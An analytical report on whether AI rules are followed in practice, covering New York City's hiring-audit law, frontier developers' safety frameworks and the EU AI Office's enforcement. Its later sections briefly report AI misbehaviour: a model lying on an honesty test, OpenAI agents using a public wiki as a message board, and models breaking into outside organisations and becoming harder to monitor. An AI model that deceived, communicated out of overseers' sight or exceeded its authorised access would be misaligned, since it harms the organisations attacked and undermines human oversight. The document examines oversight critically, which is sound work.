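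In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. She described an "education-first approach". In its response to the state, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints, more use of technical experts, and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

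### New York City in 2026

The city's attitude has changed since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became head of the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders research into how such tools affect employees.

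More staff and a tougher commissioner make inspections more likely, but the department has many other priorities, including subscriptions and hidden fees. The law still lets employers judge whether it covers them. Better inspectors could test those judgements by asking to see how a company weighs its scores, but they could not require an audit from an employer that shows it gives the score slightly less weight than an interview.

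Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but dropped its central requirement. Its new law takes effect in October 2027 and requires employers to notify people about automated tools but doesn't require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone claims discrimination. Employers will have a good reason to test properly if courts and the commission examine the results, but those bodies could repeat the deference Edelman found if they only ask whether a test took place.

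### Which view the record favours

New York's experience is closest to the view that rules become ceremony, but it fits only partly. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to adopt the structures that society demands, whereas most employers in the 2023 sample displayed nothing. The department's conduct fits their theory better, because its review of the 32 companies resembled the inspections they described, in which outsiders accept appearances. Meyer and Rowan argued that inspectors avoid looking closely to protect a stable relationship, but that may not be needed to explain this review, since the department says it lacked money and expertise.

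Even full compliance with the law could fail to serve its purpose, because an employer can publish a very poor ratio and change nothing. This is a weakness in the law's design, and nobody has yet measured well whether hiring in the city became more or less fair.

The city postponed the law twice and required little more than an audit, a web page and a notice, so the record fits poorly with the view that companies will obey later and simpler rules. Defenders of simplicity can fairly answer that the law's definition of a covered tool was complicated. Consumer Reports describes the researchers' proposal to cover any tool that ranks applicants, regardless of how much the employer relies on it. That rule would be simpler but would also cover more employers, which is not usually what companies mean when they ask for simplification.

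Recoupling has not had a fair test in New York, since the research that supports it found improvement mainly where regulators inspected. There is some reason for hope in Gujarat, where plants cut their pollution once a regulator that already imposed penalties also received more accurate reports. State auditors could run a useful test by reviewing the same 32 New York companies again in 2027, along with a random sample of employers that say the law doesn't apply to them, and comparing the results with the city's findings.

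## Do frontier developers follow the safety frameworks they publish?

New York City specified what employers' bias audits must measure, but the laws on frontier AI leave more to the companies. A developer writes its own safety framework, tests its models against it and judges the results. It may also rewrite the framework at any time, so it can stay in compliance by changing either its practices or the framework.

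### How promises became legal duties

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing similar frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the large American developers also promised to follow them.

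The EU's Code of Practice made safety frameworks a way of showing compliance with the AI Act. When it came out in summer 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has released a public-domain template for companies that need a framework for the Code. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and combines sample wording with blanks for the company to fill in. The template could save an honest developer weeks of drafting, but it could also let a careless one produce a respectable document within a day.

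SB 53 went further in January 2026 by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. Anthropic supported the law, and *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company as writing that it ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Developers can apparently still weaken their commitments openly. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 50 on a danger test, and a new model scores 55. Releasing the model without changing the limit would break the law. But the developer could raise the limit to 60 the day before the launch and apparently break no rule about frameworks, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

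### OpenAI's high-risk coding model

The first public test of the law came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to be in place before the company releases a model it rates "high" in a risk area. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, that this was the first launch it had treated as high in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards included automated monitoring and a scheme that gives trusted users access to the more advanced capabilities.

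The dispute is about a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, an advocacy group for which Gallagher writes, alleged that the high cybersecurity rating triggered these too and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in this model, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

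OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

OpenAI's reading may well be what the framework's drafters intended. But the company published the clarification along with the model, when it could easily have amended the framework first. It also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It added cybersecurity safeguards even though it could not prove that the model was dangerous in that area, but it left out autonomy safeguards based on the results of substitutes for a definitive test, which it did not have. The Midas Project objected that an older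 and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

None of this proves a violation. California's attorney general could settle the matter, but the office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. If OpenAI's reading stands, the law will have a weakness that legislators may not have expected, because a developer benefits from vague wording and then gets to interpret that wording itself.

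### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

The Midas Project also documented disputes at Google and xAI. It argues for stricter rules, so it has an interest in finding breaches, but it put questions to Google, and Gallagher's account includes both companies' replies.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week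 after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

Even if Google's first answer were true, the commitment could still apply, because it covers updates as well as new models, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. The second answer is better. If Google did run new evaluations, it may have kept the commitment and only failed to show that it had. The public can't tell whether it did. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, so whether a product counts as a new model or a mode of an old one can determine what the public gets to read.

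The xAI case is simpler because its framework set a numerical limit. The version published in August 2025 barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models do, than when it only talks.

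xAI's excuse could be a reasonable amendment. A model that only writes code may have few occasions to mislead anyone about politics or medicine. But it wasn't in the rule that the company had published days earlier. Of the three disputes this comes closest to policy–practice decoupling: there was a clear limit, the company displayed it, and the product exceeded it. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so California could not have acted.

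A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Auditors in Gujarat also reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal maximum, but one score isn't enough to establish a pattern. xAI may have trained the model to be more honest because of the limit, which would be a small success for the framework, or may have trained the model to do better on the test.

### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

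Anthropic has been unusually open about changing its promises. In its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

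Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic has since revised the text four times, and version 3.4, in force since July, was still current when it updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company now promises to delay. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

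| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
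| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | To "strongly consider" a pause |

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one of the competitors has poor safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. Many people see the industry roughly this way today, and this is also when a binding promise would hurt Anthropic most.

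The company's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on all developers. If Anthropic stopped while others continued with weaker precautions, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models exist before the results arrive. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards the old policy foresaw. A RAND report found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need government help.

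Anthropic writes that it could have kept the old structure by defining future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. This is a good argument for revising the policy openly, but a weaker one for this particular revision, because the company could have kept a firm commitment to the safeguards it knows how to build.

Holden Karnofsky helped to design the original policy before he worked at Anthropic, and later argued for the new one. He has said, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old commitment created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" inside the company. He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also gives this incentive as one reason for the change, since a company that avoids declaring that it has reached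 a threshold may give a misleading picture of the risk.

This account is valuable because it comes from an insider and is unflattering to the employer. It also suggests how decoupling could arise among people who care about safety, without anyone ignoring the policy. They would only have to interpret each doubtful test result in a way that let work continue, and doubtful results were becoming more common.

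### A second document for the law

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Wu reported that Anthropic was the first major technology company to release its plan for complying with the law. The company could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much less detailed than that policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. He concludes that Anthropic's detailed promises are in a voluntary document, so the state can enforce only the vague ones.

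Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for having a separate legal framework. Its voluntary policy focuses on the most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. The company says it will address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents to keep the policy focused. This explains why the framework exists but not why it is thin, if Gallagher is right that it is. A company could write a legal framework that covers the whole statute and also repeats its strongest voluntary commitments.

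A lawyer at any company would have reason to advise against putting voluntary commitments in the document SB 53 requires, because the attorney general can sue over every firm promise made there but mostly can't sue over promises in the voluntary document. This is a defect in the law's design, since the developers with the most ambitious policies have the most to lose by making them legally enforceable. Voluntary publications still have some legal force, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should cover much of what Anthropic voluntarily publishes about its models.

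If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, Version 3.0 would still have been lawful, because Anthropic published the change and its reasons at once. But if the company broke a commitment without first removing it, it could face a penalty in addition to the embarrassment and perhaps resignations it would face today.

### Decoupling, legal caution or honest revision

Dropping the pause commitment was not policy–practice decoupling by the definition used for the Uber case, because Anthropic changed the formal rule in public, explained why, and stopped claiming to follow the old one. Legislators did something similar when they softened the AI literacy duty. This does not settle whether Anthropic's revision was wise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises.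 People who joined, funded or praised Anthropic because of the old commitment have a fair complaint even if nobody deceived them.

Anthropic keeps two documents mainly out of legal caution. This would become decoupling if Anthropic cited the detailed policy as proof of its legal obligations. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary, which is evidence against decoupling, but a politician or journalist who hears that "Anthropic's safety framework is now legally binding" could easily think this refers to the detailed policy.

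The better evidence that Anthropic has departed from its rules comes from the company itself. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and found four instances in which it had fallen short. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced some test tasks named in the policy without amending it. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and so might have underestimated what it could do. In one domain, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the required safety margin, under which a model had to be safe even if the next one used six times as much effective computing power.

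Anthropic judged that none of the four instances posed more than minimal risk. That is probably right for the three-day delay but less obvious for the weak testing. In three of the instances, Anthropic's remedy included changing the rule: it doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the wording on test tasks, and dropped the numerical margin because nobody could yet measure it. These changes are all defensible, but they also show how a company can bring its framework and its practice closer together without changing the practice much.

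A later and more serious lapse involved Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in these classifiers that it had not noticed before. Such classifiers are central to what Anthropic promises about chemical and biological weapons. This looks like what Crilly and colleagues called muddling through, since the company wanted the safeguard and mistakenly believed it was working. No outsider could have found the gap from published documents, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic reported it.

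### A threshold that was hard to recognise

Applying a numerical threshold in a safety framework can take a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two normal years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies both the computing used in training and the efficiency of the methods by three, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

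Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version makes clear that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. On the scale of the policy's example, 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold gain in a year and a factor of two would mean 81-fold, but nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to be meaningful.

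In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a share prospectus that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

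Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold in July, a week before the date on which METR thought the company might already have crossed it. The timing could look suspicious, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to adjust or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But Anthropic gave its reasons for the new wording, and four months later it declared the threshold met based on a forecast. A company determined to avoid the declaration would probably have waited for more data.

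By then the declaration also had milder consequences for the company. Crossing a threshold could have meant a pause under the old policy, while the new one calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. This fits Karnofsky's argument, which implies that a company will admit danger more readily if the admission doesn't stop its business. If that explains the declaration, the public got better information but a weaker commitment, and whether the change was worthwhile depends on whether anyone acts on the information.

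### The AI Safety Index

Individual disputes can't show how developers compare. The best-known attempt at a systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute collected public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June, and sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades. The grades use the American university scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

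The table gives the overall results from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the grades for safety frameworks alone. The earlier framework grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
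| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F |

Anthropic's framework grade rose in the same half-year that it dropped its pause commitment, though the panel that graded it urged it to reverse that change. These judgments are compatible because version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports and provisions for outside review, and the grade evidently measures a framework's overall quality. It doesn't measure whether a company follows its framework, so a developer could in principle score well with a good framework that its engineers had never read.

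The written findings are more useful on that point. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous limits. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which is consistent with what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. At OpenAI, managers can override the Safety Advisory Group, whose judgement the company cited to defend GPT-5.3-Codex. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who, apart from senior executives, could stop a release. These committees resemble the formal structures Meyer and Rowan described, although managers may still usually listen to an adviser they can overrule.

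Mistral, which signed the EU's Code, came last, and the panel advised it to publish a full safety framework. Not having published one does not necessarily breach the Code, because its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Still, Mistral's case suggests that signing the Code is poor evidence of what a developer does in practice.

The graders are not neutral. One founded Encode, whose lawyer criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, and several have long warned of existential risk from AI. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how far the experts disagreed. Publishing more helps a company on transparency but also exposes it to criticism that a secretive rival avoids. The broad ranking is believable, particularly the gap between the top three and the bottom three, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

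### When a framework changed something

Frameworks have also led developers to change their products. Several added protections against biological weapons in 2025, and Anthropic gives the most detail about how it did so. To meet the requirements of its third safety level, it built classifiers that check both what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Its policy had made these safeguards a condition of launching a model, which helped get the growing company to take the work seriously. That month, however, Anthropic also amended the level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question didn't warrant it.

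OpenAI also followed its framework in treating GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk without proof, although safeguards were missing. Anthropic kept a smaller promise, made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met another goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but an outsider could at least check it because the goal included a date and a comparison.

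Outside reviewers with access can be blunt. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism does not fit Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which inspectors prefer not to look closely.

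The largest change came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. News reports differ on whether the company pushed back the model's training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), delayed its release (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), or paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company wants the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on users' intentions and human values. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, and may extend the delay in January.

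Anthropic delayed a model even though it had given up its general promise to do so nine months earlier. Its policy did not clearly require the delay. The policy may still have played a part, because the delay's aims match what it plans for a threshold that the company had declared met three weeks before. Other pressures were just as visible. Safety researchers had left, and protesters had gathered outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading. Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident.

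Gallagher argues that a company that pauses alone will always be at a disadvantage, and the old policy's critics inside Anthropic thought much the same. Yet Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence against the claim that investors will punish any pause, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and six weeks is a short time.

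### Whether employees can object

Employees are usually the first to know when a company departs from its framework, so a framework works better when they can object safely. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but judged that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. If that judgment is right, Meta's practice falls short of the policy its staff would use to report other departures from its rules.

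Contact with outside evaluators is harder to judge. Suppose a researcher doubts that a model has passed its tests and shares the results with an evaluator, and the company fires the researcher for mishandling confidential information. The company's complaint may be valid, since a developer that gives evaluators confidential data needs rules about who can share what, and an employee can break those rules for good reasons. Either way, colleagues with similar doubts would have a new reason to keep quiet, or at least to ask a lawyer first.

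SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and companies have their own procedures. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises not to retaliate, and reports to its board every quarter on the complaints it receives. Edelman found that American judges accepted such procedures too readily. The number of complaints that led to a change would be better evidence than the existence of a reporting channel.

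### Who should write the rules?

SB 53 prescribes little by design. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces this approach to the governor's veto of an earlier bill, after which he convened experts to work out a policy for frontier models. In Gallagher's summary, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks this approach is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, and the people who build it should take the lead.

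The record partly supports Ball's argument. Anthropic had to rewrite a single threshold twice in four months, and a legislature that had fixed the threshold's wording in 2023 would now be enforcing an obsolete rule. But the argument is about who knows enough to draft technical rules, and drafting skill was rarely the problem in the disputed cases. xAI knew what "more than half" meant, and OpenAI could have settled the meaning of its own sentence before the launch. A law could leave the technical content to companies and still require them to publish an interpretation before relying on it, or to wait some weeks before a weaker version takes effect.

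Gallagher would go further and take the drafting of safety frameworks away from the companies. In American accounting, a private board of specialists writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board, so no company chooses the standard its auditor applies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which governments define the results they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. On this argument, auditors alone would not be enough, because a company can easily pass an audit against a framework that contains no requirements.

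Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and for evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access. The policy limits the annual outside review that Anthropic already commissions to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could confirm that every report came out on time without assessing whether any of them was right.

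An outside body would have some of the same problems. If licensed bodies compete for developers' business, developers can choose the most lenient, as Gujarat's factories could. An independent board also would not have known in July whether a factor of 1.97 was really a factor of two. But it would have had no product to launch, and it could have told OpenAI in January what the company's framework meant.

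## Can regulators find and punish paper compliance?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to question providers of general-purpose models about their safety frameworks and investigate beyond what they write about themselves. Finding paper compliance depends on how the Office uses that power, and fines may or may not be large enough to deter it, given what a company gains by cutting corners.

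### What the AI Office can do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on each other. The Office can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the provider to comply, add safeguards, restrict the model in Europe, or withdraw or recall it. Before giving such an order, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can make those commitments binding and take the matter no further.

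The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine providers for false, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. The same maximum applies to these fines, so a company can be fined as much for misleading the AI Office as for the fault it was concealing. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent, but in the Act that figure applies to misleading national authorities and notified bodies.

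The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This should make proxy gaming harder, because a provider that can't see the test tasks can't train its next model on them. The Commission, not the provider, chooses the experts, and it considers their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

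Ordinary cases will be slower. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, usually up to a limit of ten years. A company would therefore find it hard to wait out a small office, but these deadlines don't require the office to act quickly.

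### What it did between August and December

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security:

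- how they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model, including through physical protection of the infrastructure;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These are sensible questions about practice, but companies answer them in writing. A developer could accurately describe a good procedure for handling outside recommendations without revealing that managers usually ignore them. To find out, the Office would have to ask for examples or interview the people who made the recommendations.

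Cornelißen reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of the others. So a developer could avoid a formal request, at least for a while, by talking to the Office.

The Commission's public tone became harsher in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. On 11 September Regnier told developers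 to "get their house in order", said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model.

By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests were useful, but they don't show that the AI Office had started using its own power to evaluate models. ENISA is a separate agency, and Anthropic had offered it access to a Mythos model before the Office could compel any company to provide access.

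In October, the Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked outside organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (9 October 2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss models that escape control, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page.

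The Commission asked more questions in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Act's testing exemption makes the legal basis uncertain, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt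 in October. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

After four months, the Office has asked many questions but has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective order or a fine. It has done better than Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts in one respect, by rejecting the first documents it received and asking what the companies had changed. New York City's department was much less demanding. But the Office's most pointed questions concern incidents that were already public. There is no evidence yet that it can discover failures in a company's safety procedures that have not made the news.

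### Who can report a hidden failure

The Office will often depend on people who work with a developer to tell it about failures such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers. It has three reporting channels.

| Who can report | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| People with a professional link to a provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders | Suspected breaches involving general-purpose models or certain AI systems | Yes, if they wish |
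| Companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches of the duties on such models, including risk assessment and security | No |
| Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |

The whistleblower channel opened in late November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It is probably the most useful of the three for finding decoupling, since an engineer can know both what the safety framework requires and what the team did. But the engineer is less anonymous if only five people had seen the reported test result.

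A company that builds on a model may notice that the documentation is wrong or that a safeguard doesn't work. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks such a company to identify itself, explain why it qualifies to complain and supply enough information to assess the complaint. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a start-up that depends on one developer's model may still hesitate to report that developer.

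Victims of an escaped model have no obvious channel for complaints. The general complaint form covers AI systems, and a company attacked by a model can use the downstream channel only if it also builds products on that model. It can still write to the Office. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that both complaint forms require contact details so that officials can check whether the complainant is eligible.

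### About 40 people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. The Commission gave a slightly higher number when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The New York Times still put the unit at about 40 in late September.

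During its current delay, Anthropic is moving more than twice as many staff to safety and security work as the Office has in its whole safety unit. The Office doesn't need to match a company's staff, because inspectors don't have to repeat all of the company's work. But one serious evaluation of a frontier model can take a team of specialists weeks, and developers release several models a year.

The Office can get help from ENISA's security specialists and from the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, most of whom work in academia. Since the panel's members have other jobs, they can advise on tests more easily than they can spend a month running one. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

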